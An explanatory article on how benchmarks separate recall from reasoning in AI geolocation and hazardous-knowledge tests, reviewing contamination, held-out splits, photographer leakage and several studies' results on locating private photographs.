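# Recall and reasoning in tests of AI geolocation, hazardous science knowledge and identification of people

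## Recall, reasoning and the purpose of a held-out test

AI models can often tell where someone took a photograph, answer technical questions in chemistry and biology, and identify a person from a few details. These abilities have honest uses, but they can also help a stalker locate someone from a photograph or a poisoner learn about a substance. Researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A model may get an item right because the answer appeared in its training data, the enormous amounts of text and images to which a developer fits the model, or because it worked the answer out. Recall means producing an answer from what the model retained from training, without looking anything up. People who build benchmarks usually treat a recalled answer as a flaw in the test, as a teacher would if a pupil had seen the exam paper beforehand. But a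 test of whether a model will give away a home's location or a dangerous fact may need to detect recalled answers.

### One road, three routes to its location

A photograph of a rural road might show patched asphalt, reddish soil on the verge, a line of short posts and some scrub, with no place name on any sign. A model given the photograph names the correct district.

The model may have stored this exact picture. Suppose the photographer posted it with its coordinates on a photo-sharing site, and the site's pages ended up in the training data. The model then only has to match the picture to its caption. This is item memorization, which means having stored the exact test item, such as a photograph with its caption or a question with its answer. It helps little with other items, and the model might fail on a photograph of the same road taken from the other direction.

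The model may instead have learned what the road looks like from other pictures in its training data, perhaps dozens of them, taken by other drivers in other seasons. This is an example of world knowledge, which means facts learned from many sources that a model can apply to items that were not in its training data. World knowledge lets a model locate a photograph taken this morning, provided the model has learned what the road in it looks like.

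The model may instead have stored nothing about this road and work out the location from clues. This is reasoning, which means combining facts in intermediate steps to reach an answer that the model had not stored. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, collected written explanations of this kind from three expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of street scenes. One explanation starts from bollards, the short posts at the roadside. Bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap are found in Austria and the countries of the former Yugoslavia. Soil, plants or lane markings can then narrow the choice.

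Reasoning from visual clues also depends on memory. An expert has to learn which country uses which bollard, because nobody can deduce it from first principles. The reasoning fails when a remembered fact is wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a Czech road, took the roadside post for the standard German design and answered Germany. A model that stored the picture remembers the whole answer, while a model that reasons from bollards and soil remembers small general facts, none of them about that particular road. The test gives both models the same credit for a correct answer.

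### Where recall stops and reasoning starts

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) offers working definitions of memorization, comprehension and reasoning for people who design tests. Memorization is the capacity to reproduce an earlier sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a language model handles text, almost exactly. It typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Comprehension is factual association that survives paraphrase. Reasoning is a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the concepts in the question to those in the answer. The length of the chain depends on the problem.

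One of their examples comes from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. The test-taker must name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who has never seen the term cannot derive it from the question. A question about a listed property of a named chemical often depends on recall in the same way.

Memorization in this sense corresponds roughly to item memorization, and comprehension to world knowledge; recall covers both. The match is loose because a definition based on near-exact wording suits text better than photographs, and some facts don't belong clearly to either category. Nwadike and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", in which a model answers a question in one direction but fails when asked for the same relation in reverse, so whether a model "has" a fact can depend on how the question is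 asked.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish knowledge retrieval from reasoning by how much the model must transform information to reach an answer. Retrieval involves little or no transformation, while reasoning composes or transforms the available information through operations such as calculation, comparison or inference. Most tasks need both, so they lie on a continuum and are labelled "knowledge-centric" or "reasoning-centric" according to which demand dominates. Wang and colleagues sort 24 benchmarks this way from their design alone, without using the measurements they later make inside the models.

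The rural road example fits a continuum between recall and reasoning better than it fits two separate categories. Identifying the country is close to plain retrieval when the photograph shows a bollard that exists in only one country, and much closer to reasoning when it shows five weak clues, each shared by a dozen countries. The same photograph can also demand more reasoning from one model than from another, because the road was in only one model's training data. So it isn't very useful to ask whether a model recalls or reasons in general. A tester can instead ask how well the model does when some specified thing was missing from its training.

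### Why testers keep items back

A held-out test is one whose items, or some stated feature of them, were not in the model's training data. The practice is much older than today's language models. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes its classic form, the test-train split. Researchers fit a model to one portion of their data and score it on the rest to estimate how it will do on future data. A model that had only stored its training examples would do perfectly on the first portion and badly on the second.

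A held-out test is less reliable for models trained on the open web, because nobody set the test portion aside for them. Their training data may contain test items or answers, a problem called contamination. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tried showed detailed knowledge of the standard test datasets on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that public geolocation test images may also have entered the training data of multimodal models and inflated their results.

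Contamination has degrees. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish dataset contamination, where the test items or near copies appear in training, from task contamination, where the model has seen many examples of the same kind of task. Someone who has seen only three school mathematics problems may need to work through several steps to solve a fourth, but after ten thousand they may solve the next one by pattern completion alone.

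Even counting the contaminated items is hard, because it is unclear whether a test question should count if, say, half of its text occurs in the training data. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, decide what counts as contamination by its effect on scores. They subtract a model's score on the apparently clean part of a benchmark from its score on the whole benchmark to estimate how much contamination raised the score. By this measure, a single occurrence in the training data could matter, and larger models gained more from contamination than smaller ones where there was still room to improve.

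The simplest defence against recall is to test a model with questions written or photographs taken after its training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. The model cannot have memorised these items, but it may still have memorised facts about their subjects. A photograph taken this morning, for example, can show a road that has appeared in images on the web for fifteen years.

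The other common defence is to keep the test secret. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guide for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises keeping questions or answers private. NIST, the US standards institute, went further in July 2026 with a programme that runs models on blind test data in a closed environment, described in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. They admit that this strict rule makes results harder for others to reproduce.

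Testers can also give the model a text or search tool that contains the information it needs. This is an open-book test; without such a source, the test is closed-book. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) calls models closed-book if they answer from their own parameters and open-book if they first fetch passages from Wikipedia. If a model fails closed-book and succeeds open-book, it probably lacked the fact but could do the rest of the task.

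In a multiple-choice test, an answer-only control shows the model the answer options without the question. If the model still scores well above chance, the options contain clues to the correct answer, perhaps because it tends to be longer than the others. Some of the model's score on the full test may then come from guessing based on these clues rather than from knowledge of the subject or reasoning about it.

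### When the remembered answer is the danger

All these precautions are meant to stop a model from getting credit for an ability it lacks. A medical exam is meant to measure skill at medicine, but a model that has memorized the answer key can score well without that skill. Memorization matters less when the harmful act is supplying a fact, such as the correct answer to a question about a dangerous substance. The person asking gets the same fact whether the model memorized it from a textbook or derived it. A model that memorized the fact therefore has the capability being tested, and a tester who discards the item as contaminated loses a true finding.

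The same score can still mislead about performance outside the test. Lewis and colleagues split a benchmark of search-engine questions by how much each item shared with the training questions. T5-11B, a closed-book model, got 77 percent right where the test question repeated a training question in nearly the same words. It got 22 percent right on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, and 9 percent where the answer was new as well. Its overall score was about 37 percent, which is not close to its score on any of the three groups. The model is old and weak by present standards, so these figures are poor evidence about current systems. But for any model, an average over remembered and unremembered items doesn't measure how well it will do on a target it has not stored.

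It is easy to confuse a model's ability to answer a particular question with an ability to answer similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Memorized items raise benchmark accuracy but may leave generalized accuracy unchanged.

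Whether recall or reasoning matters more depends largely on whether the targets repeat. The properties of a known substance are the same for everyone who asks, so a test item can be identical to the real target. Photographs and people differ from case to case. A stalker has a picture that no benchmark contains, so a model's success on famous benchmark images helps the stalker only if it carries over to that picture.

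Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other resources at hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives internet search as an example of a baseline. A model may recall a fact perfectly and still add almost nothing, because a search would have found it in a minute. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, and holding out test items cannot replace that comparison.

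### Four things a test can hold out

A held-out test may keep the item, the entity, the source or the fact out of the training data. A good score supports a different claim in each case, so the term "held out" is not very informative unless researchers specify what they excluded.

A tester who holds out the item uses a new photograph of a road or a new wording of a question. Success then supports the claim that the model is doing more than replaying a stored item. For photographs that is a modest claim, because a new picture often shows somewhere at or near a place in the training data. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) found that in common benchmarks of Flickr photographs, between 87 and 97 percent of test locations were within one kilometre of a training location.

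Holding out the entity means keeping the place, molecule or person out of the training data. For the rural road, the training data would contain no picture of that stretch, whoever took it. Success then supports the claim that the model can handle places it does not already know. Astruc, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *OpenStreetView-5M*, built their collection of street-level photographs this way, with no training image within a kilometre of any test image, because otherwise geolocation "can reduce to place-recognition". This separation applies only to models trained on that collection. A general-purpose model trained on the web may have seen pictures of the same road elsewhere, so anyone who describes places as held out needs to say which training data excluded them.

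The source is the person or thing that produced the items, such as a photographer, a camera car, a laboratory or an author. Astruc and colleagues relate that GeoGuessr players can recognize Ghana from a piece of duct tape on the roof rack of the Google car that filmed it. The tape belongs to the car, so a player who relies on it would struggle with a tourist's snapshot. To hold out the source, a tester uses pictures from a photographer whose work is absent from the training data. Success then supports the claim that the model uses the scene itself rather than the photographer's habits or equipment. Few geolocation benchmarks do this. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 98 percent of the test images in OpenStreetView-5M came from photographers who had also contributed training images, despite the one-kilometre gap. When they separated the photographers, three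 methods lost between 27 and 39 percentage points of accuracy at naming the country. Other fields adopted such splits earlier; medical imaging studies, for instance, split their data by patient.

The last option is to hold out the fact. A chemist might measure some property of a familiar solvent for the first time after a model's training cutoff. The training data would include plenty about the solvent but not the new value, so a correct prediction comes from inference or luck, as long as the model has no search tool. Repeated success supports the claim that the model can infer facts missing from its training data. Clean examples are hard to find. The questions with new answers in the work by Lewis and colleagues fall short because the answers were missing only from the question-and-answer pairs used for the final stage of training. T5-11B had already been trained on a large body of other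 text, so some of its 9 percent may be ordinary recall.

A test should hold out only what would be new to the model in the misuse that people fear. To find out whether a model could locate a stranger's home from a new photograph, a tester should hold out the item and the source. The place does not need to be held out, because real roads often have other pictures online and a real stalker would benefit from them. To find out whether a model could provide a known hazardous fact, new wording is enough. Holding out the fact too would test whether the model could discover it, and a model could fail that test but still be able to recite hazardous facts from a textbook.

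## Locating photographs that the model cannot have seen

A photograph that a stalker wants to locate is usually new to the model. Several researchers have tried to recreate that situation by using pictures from private albums, taking new ones, or removing certain photographers' pictures from an existing benchmark. Their scores are hard to compare. In one study, the best model identified the right place for two thirds of the photographs, while in another, the best model got within 100 kilometres for only about one street scene in nine. Much of this gap comes from the choice of pictures and what counts as a correct answer.

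### What counts as a correct location

A tester who knows a photograph's true coordinates can measure how far away the model's guess is along the Earth's surface. Researchers usually report the share of guesses that fall within a set distance. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of 1, 25, 200 and 750 kilometres, which roughly correspond to finding the street, city, region and country. Other tests check whether the model named the right city or country. In those tests, a guess two kilometres off can count as wrong if it falls across a border, while a guess that correctly names Russia can count as right even if it is thousands of kilometres off.

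A third measure, GeoScore, gives a guess that is *d* kilometres off 5,000 × exp(−*d*/1492.7) points. A perfect guess scores 5,000, a guess 25 kilometres off scores about 4,920, and a guess 1,000 kilometres off scores about 2,560. This scale suits a game played over the whole world, but a guess 25 kilometres off is almost useless to someone looking for a particular house, so a high average GeoScore is weak evidence that a model could help a stalker.

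Refusals complicate all of these measures. Jiang and colleagues, for example, count any answer without valid coordinates as a miss, even if the model refused to answer. The resulting score describes what a user gets by asking, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that refuses may still be able to locate the photograph.

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which pictures a tester picks. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four public collections. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, came within one kilometre on 61 percent of a set of pictures chosen to resemble social media posts. On 500 street-level pictures from OpenStreetView-5M, it came within 100 kilometres only 11.6 percent of the time. About 85 percent of the social-media-style pictures contained text, such as shop signs, whereas the street-level pictures came from all over the world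 and showed fewer landmarks. Both sets were public, so neither score rules out that GPT-4.1 had seen the pictures in training.

### A small set of private photographs

For *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues (2026) used photographs that they or people they knew had taken and never put online, so that the models could not have seen them. The pictures show towns, coasts, mountains and countryside in thirteen European countries and Mexico. The models did not get the files' metadata, which can include GPS coordinates.

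Di Gisi and colleagues gave nine models the photographs with four kinds of prompt. The plain prompt asked only for a place name. A second asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and a third encouraged it to think step by step but let it print only the answer. The fourth, called ReAct, had the model alternate between making observations and drawing conclusions from them. The researchers scored each answer by exact position, by whether it fell within 50 kilometres of the true location, and by country.

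With the plain prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the exact position for 66 percent of the photographs, came within 50 kilometres for 78 percent and named the right country for 93 percent. Smaller models did much worse. Qwen 3 8B, which can run on a single computer, scored 22, 39 and 51 percent on the same measures. "Exact" is defined loosely as either the precise place or the right city, so a model that names Copenhagen but not the street passes.

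Di Gisi and colleagues state that they used 100 photographs, but their scores almost certainly come from 41. With 100 photographs a score could be any whole percentage, yet all 108 percentages in the results match fractions of 41. For example, 66 percent is 27 out of 41, 78 percent is 32 and 93 percent is 38. Scores of 50, 60, 70 or 75 percent, which 41 photographs cannot produce, never appear. The only irregularity is 58 percent, which appears three times and matches 24 out of 41 only if rounded down. Di Gisi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they mention removing a substantial number of pictures to protect people's privacy, which may account for it.

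With only 41 photographs, chance could have shifted the scores considerably. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 51 to 78 percent for the exact score, 63 to 88 percent for the 50-kilometre score, and 81 to 97 percent for the country score. With 100 photographs, the interval for the exact score would have been narrower, about 56 to 75 percent. The intervals also assume a random sample of the photographs of interest, but these were holiday photographs from one group of researchers and their friends.

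The small number of photographs weakens the comparison of prompts most. One photograph is worth 2.4 percentage points, so Gemini 3 Pro's exact scores of 66, 63, 66 and 61 percent under the four prompts amount to 27, 26, 27 and 25 photographs. Di Gisi and colleagues conclude that models do better when they reason silently, because written reasoning adds errors. In their strongest example, Gemini 2.5 Flash got five more photographs right than with the plain prompt when told to think step by step and print only the answer. The open model LLaMA 4 Maverick, which they also stress, got two more right. Their explanation could be right, but testing it would take many more photographs. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 8B, however, is far too large to be luck.

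Di Gisi and colleagues argue that unpublished pictures remove the risk of memorization. They remove the risk of item memorization, but a model can still draw on world knowledge. The paper's examples include three pictures that Gemini 2.5 Pro located correctly. One shows Porto Timoni, a pair of beaches on Corfu that appear in many travel pictures. Another shows Isla Holbox, a Mexican resort island, where the model's answer drew on wooden posts that visitors often photograph. The third shows a street in Copenhagen with a readable shop name and a bus stop display that gives the street's name. The model may have done little more than recognize a familiar view in the Porto Timoni picture and read a sign in the Copenhagen one.

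Given a photograph of a small harbour in Marzamemi, Sicily, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered Tyre in Lebanon under one prompt and a beach in Crete under another. It had identified palm trees, boats and warm light, which are common across much of the Mediterranean. For a photograph of a park in Milan, it named a different park in the same city under one prompt. Di Gisi and colleagues discuss that answer as an error, although it meets their definition of an exact position.

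### Earlier tests with personal photographs

Scott Alexander had tried much the same idea informally in 2025, after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's model o3 had identified a Californian beach from a picture of sand, surf and a kite. Alexander describes the test in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The first picture, from Google Street View, showed an almost featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico. The others were old personal photographs that were not online. To clear the metadata, Alexander took screenshots and saved them again in an image editor. He also flipped every picture left to right to make matching with Street View harder, and used only one picture from within a thousand miles of his location so that his internet address would give o3 little help.

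For the picture of the plain, o3 named the right region, though its more specific guess was about 110 miles off. The result that drew most attention was for a picture of rocks and a home-made flag on a trekking route in Nepal, which o3 correctly placed just north-east of the village of Gorak Shep, give or take eight kilometres. It did badly on the rest. It placed a Californian dorm room in Ohio and a patch of Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest, and it mistook a close-up of the Mekong for the Ganges. When shown a full view of the Michigan house where the lawn was, it guessed a suburb of Minneapolis.

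Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* includes a reader's objection that the Nepal guess was easier than it looked, because someone who plants a flag among high rocks is quite likely to be near Everest. Alexander replies there that o3's reasoning included the right trail as well as the mountain. He then tried other vague mountain pictures. The model recognized Mount Fuji but failed on Mount Olympus in Greece, which was only its third guess even after it had seen the uncropped photograph.

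Other readers ran their own tests. One tried ten photographs, and o3 named the exact resort in Costa Rica and, after a follow-up question, came within a kilometre in Jerusalem, but it placed a scene from central Illinois in Japan. Another reader reported poor results on Siberian streets. The first reader concluded that o3 did best at tourist destinations. Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb, since far more visitors take photographs on the Nepalese trail than on the Michigan street. The evidence is thin because people chose their own pictures and the instructions also permitted web searches, but the rule is still a good hypothesis about the model's world knowledge.

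Another reader, Daniel Kang, suggested that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on many GeoGuessr-style problems, since they are hard to solve and easy to check. That would be a form of task contamination, which testing on new photographs does not prevent. Alexander thought this plausible but noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had probably received less of this training, did almost as well on one geolocation benchmark. Whether o3 was trained this way makes little difference to the risk, because a model can apply what it learned from practice on street scenes to a stranger's photograph.

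Private test sets also shrink as their photographs are published. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* repeated an earlier trial that had used 25 of the investigative journalism group's own holiday photographs, but it had to drop five that the group had published in its article about the first trial. Google's AI Mode, a search product, won the second trial in August 2025. It was the only tool to recognize the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel. Most earlier models had picked another Dutch beach town with a Ferris wheel. Because AI Mode can search the web, its success doesn't show what the underlying model had stored.

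Testers can also use pictures collected after a model's training data ends. *GEO-Detective* (2025) avoids contamination by using DoxBench, a set of 500 pictures collected in six Californian cities in April 2025. This protection becomes less certain with each new model, because later training data may include the pictures.

### Street View pictures against fresh photographs of Seoul

None of these tests includes a control, so a score such as 66 percent on unseen photographs cannot be compared with the model's score on similar pictures that it may have seen. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, come closest to such a comparison. Their benchmark, KoreaGEO, contains 1,080 Street View pictures from South Korea, of which 270 show Seoul. To check for contamination, often called leakage, they took 270 photographs of their own in Seoul, with the same mix of places, such as markets,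 temples and housing. They then gave both sets to seven models and told the models that the pictures came from South Korea.

If the models had stored the Street View pictures, they should do worse on the fresh ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to fit this pattern. It placed 28.5 percent of the Street View pictures within one kilometre of their true location, but only 23.7 percent of the fresh ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have been exposed to Street View data or was more familiar with it, which is plausible because Google owns both.

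But the numbers support it only weakly. The drop is 13 photographs out of 270, and two samples of this size would differ by that much about one time in five even if the model were equally good at both kinds of picture. GPT-4o mini's score also fell by 13 photographs, and o3's rose by 13. A model that had stored pictures with their coordinates should have its biggest advantage within 100 metres, but at that distance Gemini located more of the fresh pictures (30) than of the Street View ones (25).

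All seven models placed a larger share of the fresh photographs than of the Street View ones within 20 kilometres of the true location, with o3 rising from 78 to 93 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to image quality, since people tend to photograph interesting things and get the text on signs in focus. Because the fresh photographs also differ from the Street View ones in camera, framing and subject, better pictures could mask a real effect of memory. A cleaner test would photograph the same spots that Street View shows, from the same height and angle. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models depended heavily on stored Street View images.

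The Seoul results also show that accuracy alone can mislead, because any test confined to one famous city rewards a model for habitually guessing that city. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, placed 97 percent of the Street View pictures from Seoul within 20 kilometres, compared with Gemini's 78 percent, because it answered Seoul for much of the country. On the full set, with pictures from all over South Korea, its score fell to 33 percent, while Gemini's was 42 percent.

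### Clues from the camera car

The duct tape that identifies Ghana is an example of what competitive GeoGuessr players call "meta", clues that come from how Google made a picture rather than what the place looks like. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a player called SamPatt, who explains that Street View cameras come in generations that differ in sharpness and in the blur around the car. Most countries have coverage from only one or two generations, and SamPatt says that the look of the picture is enough to identify the country in some cases, especially India. In Nigeria and Tunisia, another car follows the camera car. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joined the pictures left visible rifts in the sky.

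Models can learn these clues too. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a system deliberately trained to recognize the generation of the Google car, a snorkel on its bonnet or specks of dirt, and to consider which roads Google has covered.

Phone pictures lack these clues, so a model's score on Street View pictures may overstate how well it would do on phone pictures, even if every Street View picture in the test is new to it. The Seoul comparison is somewhat reassuring, because the models kept their accuracy without the camera car. But it doesn't rule out the problem, because the country was already known in that comparison, and these clues mostly reveal the country.

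### Recognizing who took the picture

Jiang and colleagues found that the training and test sets of OpenStreetView-5M share photographers, which creates a similar problem. Someone who uploads thousands of street pictures tends to use one camera, hold it in one way and stay in a few regions. If such a person contributes a picture of a Bulgarian road to the training data and another, taken 50 kilometres away, to the test, a program can match the two by their colours, lens and visible bit of dashboard, and answer Bulgaria without learning anything about Bulgarian roads. Even a gap much wider than one kilometre between training and test pictures would not prevent this, because 87 percent of the test pictures that lie at least 100 kilometres from any training picture still come from photographers who also contributed to the training data.

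To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues divided OpenStreetView-5M again so that each photographer appears only in the training set or only in the test set. They kept the old one-kilometre gap and nearly the same mix of countries in the test set. This left about 4 million training pictures, or 82 percent of the original set. Because a smaller training set could lower scores by itself, they also trained control models after removing the same number of pictures at random. The random cut changed accuracy at naming the country by at most 1.2 percentage points. With photographers separated, PLONK, a specialized method that generates likely coordinates, fell from 73 percent in the control to 47 percent. A classifier that assigns each picture to a cell on a map fell from 59 to 20 percent.

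Removing a photographer may also remove the only training pictures of some region, and the methods would then fail because they had never seen the place. Jiang and colleagues checked this by looking only at test pictures from map cells that still had training pictures. PLONK's loss of accuracy shrank from 27 points to 25, so missing regions explain little of it. Accuracy hardly changed on pictures whose photographers had stayed in the training set.

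Nearest-neighbour retrieval, the simplest method in the study, finds the most similar picture in a database and copies its location. For 58 percent of the test pictures, the most similar picture came from the same photographer. Choosing at random among database pictures about as far from the correct location as the match would have given 32 percent. When the match was between 200 and 1,000 kilometres from the correct location, it came from the same photographer 45 percent of the time, against an expected 10 percent. Recognizing the place can hardly explain matches that far away.

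Separating the photographers changed which methods ranked highest. Jiang and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how often they named the right country in a sample of 5,000 pictures. The table shows six of them, including two general-purpose models that had no access to either training set.

| Method | Usual training data | Photographers separated |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK (specialized) | 73.6%, 1st | 46.9%, 4th |
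| GeoRanker (specialized, searches a database) | 70.8%, 2nd | 47.8%, 3rd |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | 70.7%, 3rd | 42.4%, 6th |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general-purpose) | 66.4%, 4th | 66.4%, 1st |
| Map-cell classifier | 60.4%, 5th | 20.2%, 11th |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (general-purpose) | 57.9%, 6th | 57.9%, 2nd |

A second experiment separates the effect of having the test pictures in a database from the effect of having other pictures by the same photographers. It uses YFCC4k, a test set of 4,536 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a database of Flickr pictures that specialized methods search for matches. The database contained 467 of the test pictures. With the original database, GeoRanker placed 32.7 percent of the test pictures within one kilometre. When Jiang and colleagues removed the 467 duplicates, along with a random selection of other pictures, the score fell to 25.1 percent.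 When they instead removed everything by the test photographers, it fell to 12.1 percent, so the first removal produced less than half of the drop that the second did.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol also moved into first and second place on YFCC4k. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the usual rankings understate the privacy risk of general-purpose models compared with specialized ones. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The two general-purpose models kept their scores because nobody had changed their training data, so they could still have benefited from training on photos by the same photographers.

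Jiang and colleagues ran one check for memorization. A model that had memorized a Flickr picture with its coordinates should sometimes give those coordinates almost perfectly. On YFCC4k, the two general-purpose models came within 10 metres for only about 0.5 percent of the pictures. G3, a specialized method, did so for 14 percent when the database it searched included the duplicates. This is good evidence that the two models rarely repeat memorized coordinates. The check would miss a model that had memorized a picture with a caption such as "Porto, 2011" instead of coordinates, and it cannot detect familiarity with a photographer.

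The same check found that 274 of the 5,000 OpenStreetView-5M pictures had GPS coordinates printed in the image, so a model could locate them without having memorised them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, placed 4.4 percent of the 5,000 within one kilometre of the true location and 4.9 percent within 25 kilometres. It had probably read the coordinates, because a model estimating locations from scenery would place many more pictures within 25 kilometres than within one.

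Whether familiarity with a photographer should count against a method depends on whether the victim has posted pictures. Jiang and colleagues removed duplicates from the YFCC4k test pictures and split the rest by whether the photographer had other pictures in the database. GeoRanker beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 6 points at one kilometre on pictures whose photographer did, and lost by 9 on the others. Someone who has posted years of geotagged pictures is easier to find if the system has those pictures, and a test that removes them would miss this danger. For someone who has posted nothing, the right test is one whose photographers have no other pictures in the database.

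### New photographs of familiar places

An unpublished picture of a much-photographed beach is new to the model, but the model will have seen the beach in other pictures. The table below lists what was new to the model in each of the main tests.

| Test | The picture | The photographer or camera | The place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private photographs from Europe and Mexico | New | Unknown | Often familiar |
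| Alexander's personal photographs | New | Probably new | Familiar in the Nepal case, otherwise unclear |
| Fresh photographs of Seoul | New | Very probably new | Familiar city |
| DoxBench | New to models with a cutoff before April 2025 | Unknown | Familiar cities |
| OpenStreetView-5M with photographers separated, for methods retrained on it | New | New | At least 1 km from any training picture |
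| The same pictures, for general-purpose models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the retrained methods were tested on places missing from their training set, and even they used image-recognition software that others had trained on other pictures. There is no result here for general-purpose models, the ones most people can use, on truly unfamiliar places. A high score on private photographs could therefore come from wide world knowledge, skilful reasoning with small clues, or both. Models' written explanations might help to tell these apart if they are accurate, and Talreja and colleagues collected their expert explanations to study that kind of question.

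Some evidence suggests that familiarity matters. In KoreaGEO, models' accuracy within 100 metres and within one kilometre was highest for tourist sights and landmarks, and lowest for residential areas and natural scenery. They placed 37 percent of urban scenes within 20 kilometres of the correct location, but 14 percent of rural ones. This agrees with the rule of thumb from Alexander's readers. But famous places also tend to look unusual, and towns have more signs to read, so a model with no special memory of landmarks would show some of the same pattern. Photographs of ordinary streets built after a model's training cutoff would help separate the two explanations, since the model could know the region but not the street.

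The tests do not fully measure the danger to people at home. Holiday pictures mostly show places that people travel to see, but a stalker is more likely to have a picture of a front garden, a balcony or the view from a bedroom window. City-level accuracy is also weak evidence of an ability to find an address. On the fresh photographs of Seoul, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 20 kilometres 90 percent of the time but within 100 metres only 11 percent. That model dates from early 2025 and current ones are probably better, but 41 holiday photographs scored by city are not enough to show by how much.

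## Whether a model's stated reasons show how it found a place

Most models that can locate a photograph will also give reasons if a user asks. These reasons would help to tell reasoning from recall if the model had used them to reach its answer. Talreja and colleagues built the GeoRC benchmark to compare models' explanations with those of human experts. The best models in their test named the right country about as often as the weakest of the three experts, but gave clearly worse reasons. The models may have recognized the places and made up the reasons afterwards, but the benchmark is weak evidence for this.

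### Explanations by GeoGuessr champions

GeoRC has 500 street scenes from popular GeoGuessr maps and 800 written explanations by three players. One of them, Radu Casapu, won the GeoGuessr world championship in 2025, and the other two rank in the top 0.01 percent of players. All three explained the same 150 scenes and then divided the remaining 350 among themselves.

A typical expert explanation narrows the location step by step. One begins with double yellow centre lines, which are common in the Americas. Wooden power poles in a North American style stand next to round concrete ones in a European style, and this mixture suggests Argentina. A chalet-like house fits the parts of Argentina that attract alpine tourists. Dry scrub and a ridge to the east fit the mountains around Córdoba, and the expert finally suggests a particular provincial road.

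The experts also depend on memory. About one in thirteen of the clues they cite is "meta", meaning knowledge about Google's cameras and coverage. For a scene in Bangladesh, an expert inferred from the green, flooded fields that Google had photographed it during the monsoon, then recalled which parts of the country have pictures from that season.

All the scenes in GeoRC come from Google Street View, and nobody kept them out of the models' training data. A correct location could therefore come from item memorization, world knowledge or reasoning, and only the explanations could help to tell these apart.

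### How GeoRC scores an explanation

In general, precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and the hit rate is the share of true cases that it finds. GeoRC adapts both measures to lists of reasons that may match only partly. A judge scores each of the model's reasons from 0 to 100 by how well the expert's explanation supports it, and the average is the precision. The judge then scores each of the expert's reasons against the model's explanation, and that average is the hit rate. The F1 score combines the two:

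F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

Suppose a model places a scene in the Philippines because of a basketball hoop, coconut palms, a power pole and a "rural atmosphere". The expert gave five reasons, which included the hoop and the palms but not the power pole or the atmosphere. The model's reasons therefore score 100, 100, 0 and 0, and its precision is 50. It found two of the expert's five reasons, so its hit rate is 40. F1 is then 2 × 50 × 40 / 90, or about 44. F1 is lower than the average of the two scores when they differ, so a model with a precision of 100 and a hit rate of 10 would get 18 rather than 55.

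The judge is a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Its scores for single explanations differed from human graders' scores by about 12 points on average. It was not consistently too generous or too strict, so most of this error should cancel out over hundreds of explanations.

A more serious limitation is that the graders' guidelines give a model credit for mentioning the same features as the expert, whatever it concludes from them. They count "White outer lines typical of Africa" as agreeing with "White outer lines typical of the Middle East". A model can therefore score highly even if it drew the wrong inference from the features or found the place in some other way.

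### Reasons invented without the picture

In GeoRC's most informative control, Talreja and colleagues told a language model the country and city without showing it the scene, then asked it to explain how one could identify the location. The model could only list what such a place usually looks like. As a lower reference point, the researchers also scored experts' explanations of different places.

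| Who or what wrote the explanation | Precision | Hit rate | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, about a different place | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Language model told the location, no picture | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
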